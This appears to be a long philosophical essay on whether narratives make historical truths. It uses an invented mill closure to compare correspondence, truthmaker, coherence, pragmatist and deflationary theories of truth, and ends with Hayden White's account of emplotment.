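# Truth as Narrative and Truth as Correspondence

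## What it means to say that narrative makes truth

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what makes a statement true, and theorists of history have argued since the 1960s about whether historians' stories can be true in the same way. Both debates bear on the idea that facts become truths only inside a narrative. The philosopher Byung-Chul Han says in *All That Is Solid Melts Into Information*, an interview with the magazine Noema, "Truth, the provider of meaning and orientation, is also a narrative." The opposing view is the correspondence theory, which holds that truth consists in agreement with the facts. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1912 that "a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact", and false when there is none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth*, this is the theory's canonical modern wording.

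Most of the debate has been about history. *Narrativity and Historical Writing*, by Lorenz, Berger and Brauch, says that narrative became an explicit philosophical question about history only in 1965, when the American philosopher Arthur Danto published *Analytical Philosophy of History*. The debate widened after Hayden White's *Metahistory* (1973), because White held that historians supply the plots of their histories rather than find them in the archives. This was awkward for a discipline that had always claimed to tell the truth, since if the plot comes from the writer, it is unclear what could make the history as a whole true.

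The disagreement is partly about the word "truth". Han uses it for whatever gives people meaning and orientation, and Kalle Pihlainen, in *Narrative Truth*, a defence of White, writes of truth "in the sense of meaning". Russell uses it for neither. A reader could accept both Russell's definition and Han's remark by giving the word two senses, which would leave little to dispute. The dispute continues because several writers think narrative also affects truth in Russell's sense.

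### Statements, facts, chronicles and narratives

A statement about a loom can be true or false, but the loom itself cannot. Philosophers call anything that can be true or false a "truthbearer", and they have proposed beliefs, statements, sentences and propositions (a proposition is what a sentence expresses). Statements and beliefs are enough to follow the dispute, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that "belief" can mean either a person's state of mind or what the person believes, and only the second can be true or false. The dispute is partly about whether a whole narrative is a truthbearer.

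"Fact" causes more trouble, because writers use it in two ways. For Russell, a fact is a piece of the world to which a true belief corresponds. In *Past Facts and the Nature of History*, Currie and Swaim (2021) take a fact to be a true description of a property of an event, and they think this usage favours neither side. Their definition is more convenient, but the ambiguity causes confusion. "There are no facts apart from descriptions" is close to a truism if facts are true descriptions, but a startling thesis if facts are pieces of the world. Currie and Swaim add that even where a fact is relative to a description, it is a fact because of the event and its properties.

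A chronicle is a list of dated statements about events, without a plot. White places it between bare annals and historical narrative. In *History and Tropology*, Frank Ankersmit (1994) borrows White's example of a medieval annalist who recorded that Charles fought the Saracens at Poitiers on a Saturday in 732. The entry is naive, but there would be no point in doubting it. It is much harder to argue convincingly that one modern historian's account of the French Revolution is better than another's, so historians lost some certainty when they stopped writing chronicles.

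Lorenz and colleagues find that the core meaning of narrative has stayed stable across decades of argument: it is the representation of real or imaginary events connected in time and by logic. In the dispute about truth, the word usually also implies that the events are selected and connected into a whole with a beginning, a middle and an end. Chiel van den Akker adds in *Knowledge and Narrative* (2025) that this unity comes from a narrative thesis, the central message that the statements of a history together support. One of his examples is Glenda Sluga's history of European diplomacy after Napoleon. A chronicle's entry for 9 March 1814 might read that four foreign ministers met around a small card table at Chaumont and vowed to continue their alliance after the war. Sluga presents the same meeting as part of the invention of the modern international order, which is her thesis and which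 nobody at the table was trying to bring about.

### A mill closes

A smaller case makes the issues easier to see. This one is invented. A textile mill has the following chronicle:

- 1990: The workers win an 8% pay rise.
- 1991: The owners draw a large dividend and buy no new looms.
- 1992: Import quotas end.
- 1994: The mill closes.

Two stories circulate about the mill's failure. Story A begins with the pay rise, which made the mill's cloth too expensive to sell against cheap imports once the quotas ended. In Story B, the owners took money out when they should have replaced the machines, and the old looms could not compete once the quotas ended. People on both sides agree about all four dates, and both stories include the end of the quotas, but it has a different role in each.

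There is also a memo dated 1991, according to which the closure was already planned. People disagree about whether it is genuine.

### Four claims

Someone who says that narrative makes truth could mean at least four things about this mill. They run from the claim that would require a realist about the past to give up the least to the one that would require giving up the most. A realist about the past thinks that what happened does not depend on what anyone later says about it.

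The *selection claim* is that a narrative determines which facts are relevant. Someone telling Story A has good reason to mention the pay rise and little reason to mention the dividend, and for Story B the reverse is true. Even the chronicle is selective, since the mill presumably also had a canteen and a leaking roof. Danto held that a question about the historical significance of an event "can be answered only in the context of a story", and van den Akker agrees, arguing that historians need narrative for as long as they have to decide which events matter and why. A realist can accept nearly all of this, and is likely to object at most that the question "why did the mill close?" selects the facts before the story is told.

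This implies nothing about whether the memo is genuine. Two historians who select differently can still test it in the same way, by examining the paper and checking whether its supposed author worked at the mill in 1991. The result matters to both of them. A genuine memo would be a problem for Story A but would not refute it, since the pay rise might have been the owners' reason for deciding on closure in 1991.

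The *reliability claim* is that a narrative determines which reports and sources count as trustworthy. Believers in Story B will find the memo what they expected, and believers in Story A will suspect that someone planted it. The mild form of the claim is ordinary good sense, since everybody weighs a surprising document against what they already have reason to think. The strong form is that there is no further standard to appeal to, because what counts as a proper test of the memo also depends on the story. Alasdair MacIntyre comes near to this when he ties standards of reasoning to traditions and the narratives in which people understand them. Jean-François Lyotard also comes near to it when he argues that modern science has relied on grand narratives for its authority. A popular version of the worry concerns conspiracy theories. *Conspiracy Stories* (Munro and Rini 2025) analyses conspiracy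 theory communities as engaged in collective projects of storytelling.

Even the strong form of the claim, that every judgement of a source depends on a story, is about trust. Either someone at the mill wrote the memo in 1991 or nobody did, whatever story people believe. One could accept the strong form and still think that stories are true or false in the ordinary sense, and that many people are stuck in a false one.

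The *whole-story claim* is that a narrative as a whole expresses something that nobody can judge true or false in the way its sentences can be. Ankersmit defends it by treating a historical narrative as a proposal to see the past from a certain point of view, which can be fruitful or useless but not true or false. Van den Akker also holds that the narrative thesis is neither true nor false, and compares it to a command to see the past in the terms it sets out. Both accept that single statements about the past are true or false, so someone who adopts their view of the mill can still accept all four dates as true.

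It is less clear what such a person would say about Story A. "Wages priced the mill out" sounds like a causal claim, and a historian could collect evidence on it, such as what rival mills paid and how much cloth they sold after 1992. Ankersmit assigns causal explanation to historical research, which deals with facts, and separates it from narrative writing. So on his own terms, the whole-story claim doesn't exempt that sentence from being checked against evidence. It would apply to how a full history might interpret the closure, for instance as the defeat of a town or the end of a way of working. It is doubtful that anyone can cleanly separate causal explanation from this kind of interpretation. Story B is a good test, because "ran it down" is partly a causal claim and partly an accusation.

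The *constitution claim* is that narratives make truths true, and that no truths exist without them. In the mill example, there was no truth about why the mill closed until somebody told the story, and on the strongest reading there was no truth even about the dates. Paul Roth defends a version of the claim for history, which he calls irrealism, and writes that an event emerges as an event "only because our interests call it into being". Nelson Goodman defended a related but broader view, that people make worlds by describing them. Richard Rorty argued that truth belongs to sentences and that human beings make sentences.

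A defender of the constitution claim could still keep Russell's formula. Kirkham (1998), in *The common essence of correspondence theories*, points out that one can hold both that truth is correspondence to facts and that facts depend on minds, as the British idealist J. M. E. McTaggart did. Such a person could say that Story B is true because it corresponds to the facts, and that storytellers made those facts. Realism and the correspondence theory are therefore best treated as separate views, although most correspondence theorists have been realists.

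The claims are ranked by how hard they are to accept, and the harder ones do not logically include the easier ones. Ankersmit, for example, holds the whole-story claim but leaves establishing facts to research, which is hard to reconcile with the strong reliability claim.

### How the claims run together

Much of the dispute comes from people who argue for a weak claim and conclude a strong one, as Currie and Swaim accuse Roth of doing. They grant that the same event can be the beginning of a movement for one historian and the middle of a process for another. The mill's closure, likewise, ends Story A and might open a history of the town's unemployment. But this does not mean, they argue, that the historian's description created the event. Roth and Fons DeWulf replied that Roth had never offered such features of narrative as the argument for irrealism. In *Minimal Metaphysics vs. Maximal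 Semantics*, Swaim and Currie concede that the two sides had partly talked past each other, but maintain that Roth still uses those features to raise problems for realism and that these problems are not real.

A subtler mistake is to think that the person who tells the story makes what Danto called narrative sentences true. These sentences describe an earlier event by reference to a later one, as in "The workers won their pay rise four years before the mill closed." Nobody could have known this when the workers won the rise in 1990, but the closing of the mill in 1994 is enough to make it true. The pay rise would still have come four years earlier if nobody had ever written about it. Currie and Swaim accept on these grounds that the past is "dynamic", meaning that past events gain new properties as history goes on, but they deny that historians have any special part in this.

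Realists make the reverse mistake. They show that the mill closed in 1994 whatever anybody says, and think this answers everyone who holds that narrative matters to truth. But it doesn't address the selection claim or the whole-story claim. Pihlainen complains about such critics, who keep insisting that there is a reality beyond language, and wonders who the anti-realists are supposed to be.

He has a point, because few writers defend the constitution claim without limits. White called the notion of a true story "virtually a contradiction in terms", which sounds like the unlimited claim, but he added that history has two kinds of truth, factual and figurative. Pihlainen allows that a single contradicting fact can disprove an overall interpretation. If the payroll showed no rise in 1990, Story A would fail as an explanation, though on his view it might keep some value as a metaphor. The unlimited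 claim would be closer to a position Gregory Currie (2011) reports in *Narrative*, that history is nothing distinct from the various conflicting versions we have of it.

The limits of Roth's own view are harder to determine. As Swaim and Currie now understand him, historical truth depends on theories and language, not on individual historians, and there may still be mind-independent facts about the past, forming some kind of "chronology". The four dated lines about the mill look like a chronology in this sense. If they can be true without a narrative, a realist will ask why "the owners bought no new looms because they meant to close" could not be true in the same way.

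## Truth as correspondence to the facts

A realist who accepts the four dated lines about the mill can explain their truth briefly. Aristotle's formula is, roughly, that people speak truly when they affirm what is so or deny what is not so. The mill closed in 1994, so anyone who says that it closed in 1994 speaks truly. This formula doesn't refer to facts or to any relation between words and things. Elsewhere, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthmaker Theory* recounts, Aristotle noticed that a certain man exists if and only if the statement that he exists is true. He still held that the statement is true because the man exists, and not the other way around. Correspondence theorists want to explain this "because". The constitution claim conflicts with it, since it explains the statement's truth by a narrative instead of by the man's existence.

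For centuries most philosophers thought the idea that truth is correspondence to the facts was too obvious to need a defence, and Descartes said he had never doubted it. It is less dominant now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2009 survey of staff at 99 leading philosophy departments, in which 50.8% accepted or leaned towards a correspondence theory, 24.8% favoured deflationism, and 6.9% favoured theories that define truth by what people could know or justify.

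### Facts and truthmakers

G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell gave the theory its modern form in Cambridge around 1910. They had earlier rejected it, holding that a true proposition simply is a fact. On that view, if "The mill closed in 1989" is false, it must still express something just like a fact, and just as much a part of the world, except that it is false. Moore and Russell came to think that there are no such things, so they made beliefs the truthbearers instead, which led to Russell's definition of 1912.

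On this view, a fact consists of particular things together with their properties or relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) uses the example of the belief that the singer Samuel Ramey sings. The corresponding fact contains Ramey and the property of singing, and it matches the belief part for part. The arrangement of the parts also matters. The owners' distrust of the workers and the workers' distrust of the owners are different facts, although both consist of the owners, the workers and distrust.

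This matching is hard to extend to complicated statements. "The workers won a pay rise or the canteen burned down" is true, but few people believe that the world contains an "or". Many metaphysicians therefore prefer the looser idea of a truthmaker, which is whatever in the world makes a statement true. The same truthmaker can make many statements true, and a statement can have more than one truthmaker. If the mill had two hundred old looms, each of them makes it true that the mill had an old loom.

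It is surprisingly difficult to define what it means for a thing to make a statement true. One proposal is that a truthmaker is a thing whose existence entails that the statement is true. The logician Greg Restall showed that this proposal, combined with a plausible assumption about either-or statements, implies that every object makes every truth true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthmakers* (2013) sets out the argument. Suppose the object is an ice floe in the Antarctic. "Grass is green or grass is not green" is true whatever exists, so in standard logic the floe's existence entails it, and the floe is a truthmaker for it. But presumably a thing makes an either-or statement true by making one of its halves true. The floe cannot make it true that grass is not green, because grass is green, so it makes it true that grass is green. The same steps apply to any object and any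 truth.

Some philosophers have tried to repair the definition by requiring the truthmaker to be relevant to what the statement is about. Others define truthmaking as grounding, so that a thing makes a statement true if the statement is true because the thing exists. This returns to Aristotle's "because" without explaining it much. According to Rodriguez-Pereyra's *Truthmakers*, some philosophers accept that reality grounds truth but deny that particular entities do the grounding. A realist needs only this weaker view in the dispute about narrative. The truth of the statement that the mill closed has to depend on what happened at the mill, whatever sort of thing a closing is.

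### What Tarski's schema adds

In the 1930s the Polish logician Alfred Tarski proposed a test for theories of truth. An adequate theory for a given language must imply, for every sentence in it, a statement on the pattern of this one: "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The pattern looks trivial, but Tarski also showed how to satisfy it for a language with infinitely many sentences. Suppose a tiny language has the names "the mill" and "the canteen", the predicates "closed" and "burned down", and the words "not" and "or". A few rules are enough:

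- "The mill" refers to the mill, and "the canteen" refers to the canteen.
- A thing satisfies "closed" if and only if it closed, and it satisfies "burned down" if and only if it burned down.
- A sentence that joins a name to a predicate is true if and only if the thing named satisfies the predicate.
- A "not" sentence is true if and only if the sentence it negates is not true, and an "or" sentence is true if and only if at least one of its halves is.

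None of the rules mentions a fact. Some philosophers, including Hartry Field in 1972, saw them as the core of a correspondence theory without facts, in which words correspond to things and the truth of sentences follows from that. Field also saw that the first rule does not explain what makes "the mill" refer to the mill, and he hoped that a theory of causal links between words and things would explain this.

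Tarski's schema is also neutral about realism. People who think truth is nothing more than verifiability can accept every instance of it by reading both halves as claims about what we could verify. And unlike Aristotle's "because", the schema's "if and only if" runs in both directions.

The schema does make the constitution claim harder to defend, though. Suppose it was not true that the mill closed in 1994 until somebody told the story. By the schema, if it is not true that the mill closed, then the mill did not close. So telling the story closed the mill, as well as making a statement true. A defender can reply that before the story there was no answer either way, or that no event of closing exists apart from some description of it. But either reply is a claim about the mill as well as about truth, and it needs its own argument.

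### Reasons for holding the theory

One reason is that a belief can be wrong even when everyone shares it. If a forger is skilled enough that all the available evidence suggests the 1991 memo is genuine, the whole town may believe it and still be mistaken. Crispin Wright found a logical sign of the same gap between truth and justification. People can lack good grounds to assert that the memo is genuine without having good grounds to assert that it is not, perhaps because nobody has examined it. But if it is not true that the memo is genuine, then it is not genuine. Ian Rumfitt replied that a theory of justified assertion can add grounds for denial and use "not true" to express them. This may account for the word "not", but the town would still have good grounds for a false belief.

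Hilary Putnam argued that truth helps explain why actions succeed, because people tend to reach their goals when their beliefs about how to reach them are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) gives the example of Mary, who wants to get to a party and believes that it is at 1001 Northside Avenue. She will probably get there if her belief is true, but probably not if the party is at 1001 Southside Avenue.

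Deflationists answer that the word "true" is dispensable here. Mary gets to the party because she believes it is on Northside Avenue and it is on Northside Avenue. Putnam's general law is then shorthand for an endless list of such explanations. Wrenn (2021) reports in *Deflating the Success-Truth Connection* that critics think these paraphrases lose the generality of the original. Philip Kitcher gave the example of people who repeatedly succeed by using a map. A list of their separate successes omits what the successes have in common, which is the map's accuracy. It is unclear which side is right, but both agree that the party's actual location explains Mary's success. No story about the party will get her there if she goes to the wrong street. So the argument supports realism better than correspondence in particular.

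The third reason is that people who disagree must disagree about the same thing. Believers in Story A and believers in Story B disagree about the memo only if there is one memo with one history. If each opinion were true relative to its own story, both groups would be right and would not be disagreeing, just as someone who says it is raining in Leeds does not disagree with someone who says it is dry in Lyon.

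### Can anyone compare a belief with a fact?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the objection that has probably done most to turn philosophers against the correspondence theory is that if truth is correspondence, nobody can know anything. To know that a belief is true, we would have to compare it with reality, but we cannot step outside our own minds to do so, and can only compare the belief with other beliefs. The objection seems even more serious for history, because past events, such as those of 1990, no longer exist for us to compare our beliefs with.

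Defenders of the correspondence theory reply that the objection confuses what truth is with how people find it out. Water is H2O, but people could tell by taste that the Nile contained water long before they knew any chemistry. In the same way, truth can be correspondence even if nobody ever checks a belief by comparing it directly with a fact. A historian who wants to know whether the workers won 8% in 1990 can't observe the event, but she can look at the payroll. If the payroll is reliable and the entry is there, she has good reason for her belief, and if the workers did win 8%, the belief is true.

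A sceptic can still ask how she knows that the payroll is reliable. The reply does not answer that question, but the question is about evidence and arises on any theory of truth. A coherence theorist is no better off, since finding out whether one belief fits with all of one's others is hardly easier.

### The slingshot

Another objection is that if true sentences correspond to facts at all, they all correspond to the same one. That would make the theory empty, because the closing of the mill would be the same fact as the whiteness of snow. Donald Davidson used the argument in 1969, adapting earlier versions by Alonzo Church and Kurt Gödel. Philosophers call it the slingshot, because it is a tiny weapon aimed at a giant. It takes four sentences:

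1. The mill closed.
2. The one thing that is Socrates, and is such that the mill closed, is the one thing that is Socrates.
3. The one thing that is Socrates, and is such that snow is white, is the one thing that is Socrates.
4. Snow is white.

Sentences 1 and 2 are logically equivalent. If the mill closed, the description at the start of sentence 2 picks out Socrates and the sentence is true. If the mill did not close, the description picks out nothing and the sentence is false. If logically equivalent sentences correspond to the same fact, then 1 and 2 do. The opening descriptions in 2 and 3 both pick out Socrates, so if swapping one description of a thing for another leaves the fact unchanged, 2 and 3 also correspond to the same fact. Sentences 3 and 4 are equivalent for the same reason as 1 and 2. On these two assumptions, then, 1 and 4 correspond to the same fact, and the same argument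 applies to any two true sentences.

A correspondence theorist can reject either assumption. John Searle rejects the first, and it does seem odd that a sentence about a mill should correspond to a fact involving Socrates. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Slingshot Argument* explains that rejecting it makes facts very fine-grained, so that two different facts can obtain in exactly the same possible circumstances. The second assumption is implausible if Russell was right that a description claims that exactly one thing fits it, rather than naming that thing. Suppose that Socrates is John's favourite philosopher. The fact that Socrates is Socrates and the fact that John's favourite philosopher is Socrates seem to be different facts, because only the second involves John.

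Neale (2001) draws a related point from a footnote by Gödel, that Russell's theory of facts depends on his theory of descriptions. In *Facing Facts*, a review of Neale's book, MacFarlane judges that the slingshot argument limits theories of facts but does not rule them out. That seems right. The argument does not affect a theory built on Tarski's rules, since such a theory does not pair sentences with facts.

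### Looms that nobody bought

The mill's chronicle records that the owners bought no new looms in 1991. This is a harder case for the view that facts make statements true, because the statement is about an absence, and it is not obvious what in the world makes it true. Russell accepted that there are negative facts, though he admitted to "an almost unquenchable desire" to avoid them.

One way to avoid negative facts is to look for a positive fact that excludes the missing one. A kingfisher is blue, and nothing can be blue and yellow all over, so it is not yellow. But "nothing can be both" is itself a negative statement, so the problem comes back. This approach also doesn't help with the claim that the owners bought no looms in 1991, because nothing they did buy prevented them from buying looms too.

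David Armstrong proposed adding a single fact in each such case, a "totality fact", which amounts to "and that is all". If we list everything the owners bought in 1991 and add the fact that these were all their purchases, it follows that they bought no looms. Totality facts also cover general truths, since a list of old looms does not entail that every loom in the mill was old unless the list is complete. However, it is hard to see why "and that is all" is not another negative fact.

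A less demanding answer is that only the simplest truths need something to make them true. "The owners bought new looms" is false because nothing in the world corresponds to it, and "The owners did not buy new looms" is true because the first statement is false. On this view, not every truth has its own truthmaker, but truth still depends on how things are.

### Coherence and pragmatism

On the coherence theory, a belief is true if and only if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. Truth is therefore a relation between beliefs, not between beliefs and something else. Harold Joachim, a British idealist, wrote in 1906 that truth is the coherence of "a significant whole", and thought that single judgements are only ever partly true. Of the classical theories, his comes closest to the idea that truth belongs to whole stories. One argument for the theory is that only a belief can justify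 a belief, so justification must consist in how beliefs cohere. If a fully justified belief is a true one, then truth must also consist in how beliefs cohere.

More than one system of beliefs can be coherent. In one system the owners planned the closure and the memo is genuine, and in another a union official forged it. If coherence is what makes beliefs true, then either the memo is both genuine and forged, or it is genuine for some people and forged for others, in which case they no longer disagree. Coherence theorists usually deny that there could be two such systems, or that a fully coherent system could be wrong, but it is hard to see why either is impossible unless beliefs determine the facts. Coherence can still be good evidence of truth, as a correspondence theorist can accept.

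The American pragmatists tied truth to inquiry and practice. Charles Sanders Peirce held that true beliefs are those that would remain settled at the end of prolonged inquiry. William James held that they are satisfactory to believe, in the sense that later experience will not conflict with them. Peirce did not reject correspondence outright, but thought it gave only a nominal definition, unconnected to experience and doubt. His theory works well for the forged memo if further inquiry would expose the forger. It works less well for facts that have left no trace. If nobody counted the people who ate in the mill's canteen on the day of the pay rise, no amount of inquiry will now settle how many there were, but a realist will say that there was still a definite number.

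### Deflationism and the constitution claim

Deflationists think that all these theories are mistaken in assuming that truth has an underlying nature. In their view, to say that "snow is white" is true is, more or less, to say that snow is white, and there is nothing more to say about truth than the instances of Tarski's schema. "Caracas is the capital of Venezuela" is true because of Venezuela's political history, and "The earth revolves around the sun" is true because of the physics of the solar system. All mammals share a common descent, but deflationists think the two truths have nothing comparable in common.

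Deflationists explain why we have the word "true" by what it lets us say. In an example from Horwich's *Truth* (1998), Oscar makes a remark about food, and a listener who trusts his judgement doesn't quite catch it. The listener can still believe that what Oscar said is true, and on learning that he said eels are good, can conclude that eels are good. The word also lets us make generalisations such as "Everything Oscar says is true", which would otherwise need an endless list.

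In *The Metaphysics of Truth*, Sher objects that people who lost truth, as in Orwell's *1984*, would lose far more than a device for generalising, because truth is also a standard for inquiry. Deflationists reply that they can state this standard: one should not assert that snow is green if it is not, and so on for every other statement. They can, but it is less clear that they can explain why people should care about it.

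Deflationism does not support the constitution claim. Horwich accepts that whenever a proposition is true, "it is true because something in the world is a certain way". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection that he is not entitled to say this. If "it is true that the mill closed" and "the mill closed" are necessarily equivalent, we can apparently swap them. "It is true that the mill closed because the mill closed" then becomes "The mill closed because the mill closed", which explains nothing. The usual answer is that "because" does not permit such swaps, even between necessarily equivalent sentences. This view of "because" is now common, so the answer is not ad hoc. It is weaker for deflationists who think the two sentences mean exactly the same.

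But a deflationist can reject the constitution claim without winning that argument, by saying that no storyteller closed the mill. That statement is about the mill and does not contain the word "true". Moore and Russell were realists before they believed in correspondence, and deflationists usually are realists too, so realism about the past does not depend on any particular theory of correspondence. Deflationism does not refute the constitution claim, however, because someone could accept every instance of the schema and still hold that narratives produced the events those instances mention. McTaggart similarly combined correspondence with facts that depend on minds.

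### What correspondence leaves open

Even if the correspondence theory is right, it gives no guidance on which truths matter. The mill's owners bought no looms in 1991, and they also bought no elephants. On the correspondence theory, both statements are true in the same way, but only the first belongs in a history of the mill. The fact that the owners bought no looms is worth mentioning only if someone expects a mill to buy them.

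The theory also does not specify how to order truths. A string of statements joined by "and" is true if each of them is true, regardless of their order or the space each receives. Two histories of the mill could contain the same true statements and pass this test equally well, even if one put the pay rise in its opening chapter and the other put it in a footnote. If one history is still truer than the other, the difference must lie in something that the arrangement conveys.

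The theory also doesn't settle what the facts themselves depend on. Sher discusses Douglas Edwards's example of the Governor of New York, an office nobody could hold unless a community accepted that there are governors. Edwards concludes that correspondence is the wrong account of truth for institutions, because people's acceptance comes first and the property follows. Sher defends correspondence but allows it to take different forms in different fields. A correspondence theorist can also reply that a community's acceptance of a governor is itself a fact, and that statements about governors are true because of it. The import quotas in the mill's chronicle, which ended in 1992, likewise existed only because people accepted that a government could impose them, whereas the looms would have been there whatever anyone thought about them.

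## Hayden White: historians supply the plot

The correspondence theory gives no reason to prefer one arrangement of the same true statements to another. The American historian Hayden White (1928–2018) thought that the past itself gives no reason either. He argued for this in *Metahistory* (1973) and in two essays, "The Historical Text as Literary Artifact" (1974) and "The Value of Narrativity in the Representation of Reality" (1980). He held that past events have no beginnings or endings of their own, and that historians provide these when they turn events into a story. In his view, the same events usually fit several kinds of story, and evidence can't show which kind is right. He concluded that the historian supplies both the plot and the meaning it gives to the events.

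### Beginnings and endings

White (1973) describes a chronicle in *Metahistory* as having no real beginning or end. It starts when the chronicler starts recording, and it could go on indefinitely. Historians turn it into a story by giving its events different roles. In White's invented example, a chronicle records that a king went to Westminster on 3 June 1321. The journey becomes a beginning when a historian adds that the king met there the man who would one day challenge him for the throne. A treaty in June 1333, after the king has beaten the rebels, can end the same story. But White's historian adds that religious strife destroyed the peace seven years later, so the treaty is only one possible ending.

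A realist can accept all this and still think it shows rather little. Historians choose whether to write about the rivalry, but they do not choose when it began. If the two men first met at Westminster in 1321, a history in which they first meet in 1325 is wrong.

White's essay on narrativity is about older records that have no story. The annals of the monastery of St Gall list the years of the early eighth century, many with nothing written beside them. The entry for 709 records a hard winter and the death of a Duke Gottfried, with no suggestion that the two are connected or that either matters more. White thought the annals reflected a different idea of how to record what happened, though modern readers tend to see them as a failure to write history. He argued that modern historians add a plot, an ending and a moral. Following Hegel, he linked the growth of historical narrative to the growth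 of law, since a story can turn out well or badly only by some standard of right and wrong. He ended by asking whether we could ever "narrativize without moralizing".

The mill's chronicle illustrates the point because it stops in 1994, though the town's history continued. A list ending in 1993 would not lead readers to blame the workers or the owners, and one ending in 2010 might be about the town's recovery.

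### Four plots

Historians also decide what kind of story to tell. White called this emplotment, and he took his four main kinds from the Canadian literary critic Northrop Frye. In *Metahistory* he matched each of them with a great nineteenth-century historian:

- **Romance:** A hero struggles against the world and finally triumphs over it, as good triumphs over evil. Jules Michelet wrote history in this way.
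- **Comedy:** Forces that seemed hopelessly opposed reach a reconciliation, at least for a time, and society is healthier for the conflict. This was Leopold von Ranke's plot.
- **Tragedy:** The hero falls, and those who survive learn which conditions of life they cannot change. White's example is Alexis de Tocqueville.
- **Satire:** People turn out to be captives of the world, and the hopes that drive the other three plots look inadequate. Jacob Burckhardt wrote like this.

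White thought that every history has a plot of this kind, even a history that seems only to describe a society's structure. He accepted that there may be other kinds of plot, such as epic, and that Frye's scheme is probably too rigid for *King Lear*. But he thought the scheme was adequate for histories, because historians "tend to be naive storytellers" who rely on conventional plots.

In "The Historical Text as Literary Artifact" he added a small piece of notation. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* stand for events in the order in which they happened, and let a capital letter mark an event that the historian treats as the key to the others. For the mill, *a* is the pay rise, *b* the dividend, *c* the end of the quotas and *d* the closure:

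1. a, b, c, d
2. A, b, c, d
3. a, B, c, d
4. a, b, C, d
5. a, b, c, D

Every line has the same events in the same order. Line 1 is the chronicle. Line 2 is Story A, in which the workers priced the mill out of the market, and line 3 is Story B, in which the owners ran it down. In line 4 the villain is free trade. In line 5 the ending gives the earlier events their meaning as steps towards the mill's closure. White compared histories like line 2 to Rousseau's account of inequality, where an original event explains all that follows, and histories like line 5 to Augustine's *City of God*.

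In this notation, a capital letter can mean either that an event caused most of what followed or that the writer gives it most of the emphasis. Whether the pay rise did more damage than the old looms depends on costs and prices, so payrolls and order books are relevant evidence. They can't show whether the closure makes a good last chapter. White's case is therefore much stronger for emphasis than for causes.

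### Whether evidence can decide between plots

*Metahistory* opens with a list of conclusions, including that the best grounds for preferring one perspective on history to another are "ultimately aesthetic or moral rather than epistemological". White's main reason was that words such as "tragic" do not describe events in themselves. The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood had thought that a historian with enough imagination finds the story that the events contain. As Subramani (2016) explains in *Hayden White and the Burden of History*, White replied that events contain only story elements and are "value-neutral" until somebody arranges them. His standard example was the French Revolution, which Michelet wrote as a romance and Tocqueville as a tragedy. White held that neither man knew more of the facts than the other, and that they differed over what kind of story best fitted the facts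 they knew.

White had another, weaker reason. He observed that the great histories of the nineteenth century survive as models even after later research has overtaken them, and inferred that nobody can "refute" them with new data. But he had said he would study only how historians built their accounts, not whether one account was more correct than another, so his study could not show that correctness does not matter. Readers may still admire Michelet for his vision of the Revolution, but someone who wants to know how many prisoners died in the massacres of September 1792 will consult later research.

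In the 1974 essay, White also admitted that a historian can "misfire". He did not suppose anyone would accept the life of President Kennedy as a comedy, though he left open whether it should be a romance, a tragedy or a satire. This admission fits badly with the rest of his account. In *Stories about Stories about History*, Levisohn (2002) argues that it undermines the separation between facts and plots. Kennedy was assassinated young, and most people think a violent early death is a misfortune. Together, the fact and the belief rule out a comedy, but somebody who sincerely thought that death was always a blessing might find a comedy suitable. So in Levisohn's view facts do bear on plots, but through other beliefs and never by a mechanical test.

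White could answer that the comedy fails because readers' beliefs would lead them to reject it. He held that historians and their readers share a sense of the forms that human affairs can take. This explanation seems incomplete, though, since readers would reject the comedy because Kennedy was assassinated in Dallas in 1963. Similarly, a historian could easily write a tragic or satirical version of the mill's history from the four dates, but a comedy needs a reconciliation, and the chronicle doesn't contain one. The historian would have to find out whether the two sides of the town ever made peace. If they didn't, the comic ending would be false as well as tasteless.

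Levisohn also argues that facts already have a form before historians write about them. Someone on the bank of the Rubicon in 49 BC could see Caesar cross it only by taking the movements of men and horses as a single event with a start and a finish. If even a crossing has that much form, there are no shapeless facts for historians to impose a form on. Levisohn concludes that plots, like facts, are constrained by evidence, though someone could instead conclude that we invent facts as much as we invent plots.

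### Why "true story" is nearly a contradiction

White's remark that a true story is "virtually a contradiction in terms" follows from his view of plots, if "true" has its ordinary sense. Suppose a story is a set of events with a plot. A statement about the events is true if they happened as it describes. For the plot to be true in the same way, the events would have to be tragic or comic in themselves, just as the mill's looms were old in themselves. White thought they are not, so he concluded that the plot has nothing to correspond to.

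When he added that all stories are fictions, he meant that people make them, not that their contents are false. He had earlier called historical narratives "verbal fictions, the contents of which are as much invented as found". That phrase caused much of the confusion because it seems to count events among the things historians invent. But in *Metahistory* he had distinguished histories from novels by saying that histories consist of events that "exist outside the consciousness of the writer". He accepted that what he called "singular existential statements", such as "The king went to Westminster on 3 June 1321", are true or false in the ordinary way. He also granted that critics can assess a history by the truth of its factual statements, though he thought this gave them no way to assess its narrative.

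White also used the word "fact" unhelpfully. "Events happen," he wrote, whereas "facts are constituted by linguistic description." This sounds like the constitution claim, but White, like Currie and Swaim, was using "fact" to mean a true description. In notes for a 2015 speech in Berlin, published by ICHTH, an international commission on the theory of historiography, White still maintained that a realistic account of the past is a construction, and that correspondence to "the facts" is not what makes it true.

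That leaves figurative truth. "The mill was the town's heart" is literally false, but it may help a listener understand the town. White thought that plots are true or untrue in roughly this sense. The philosopher Louis Mink had come to a related view, that a whole narrative is more than the sum of its statements.

### Narrative truth

Pihlainen's account of "narrative truth" is the best current statement of White's position. It separates constructing an interpretation, which historians do, from trying to falsify it, which they or others may do. Critics tend to merge the two. Facts can show that an interpretation is false, but they are not enough to construct one, because no collection of facts entails that a closure was a defeat or a liberation. Pihlainen adopts the theorist Keith Jenkins's slogan that there is no entailment from fact to value. The ending of a narrative always involves a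 value judgement, so nobody could derive a whole narrative from the archive, however much of it survived.

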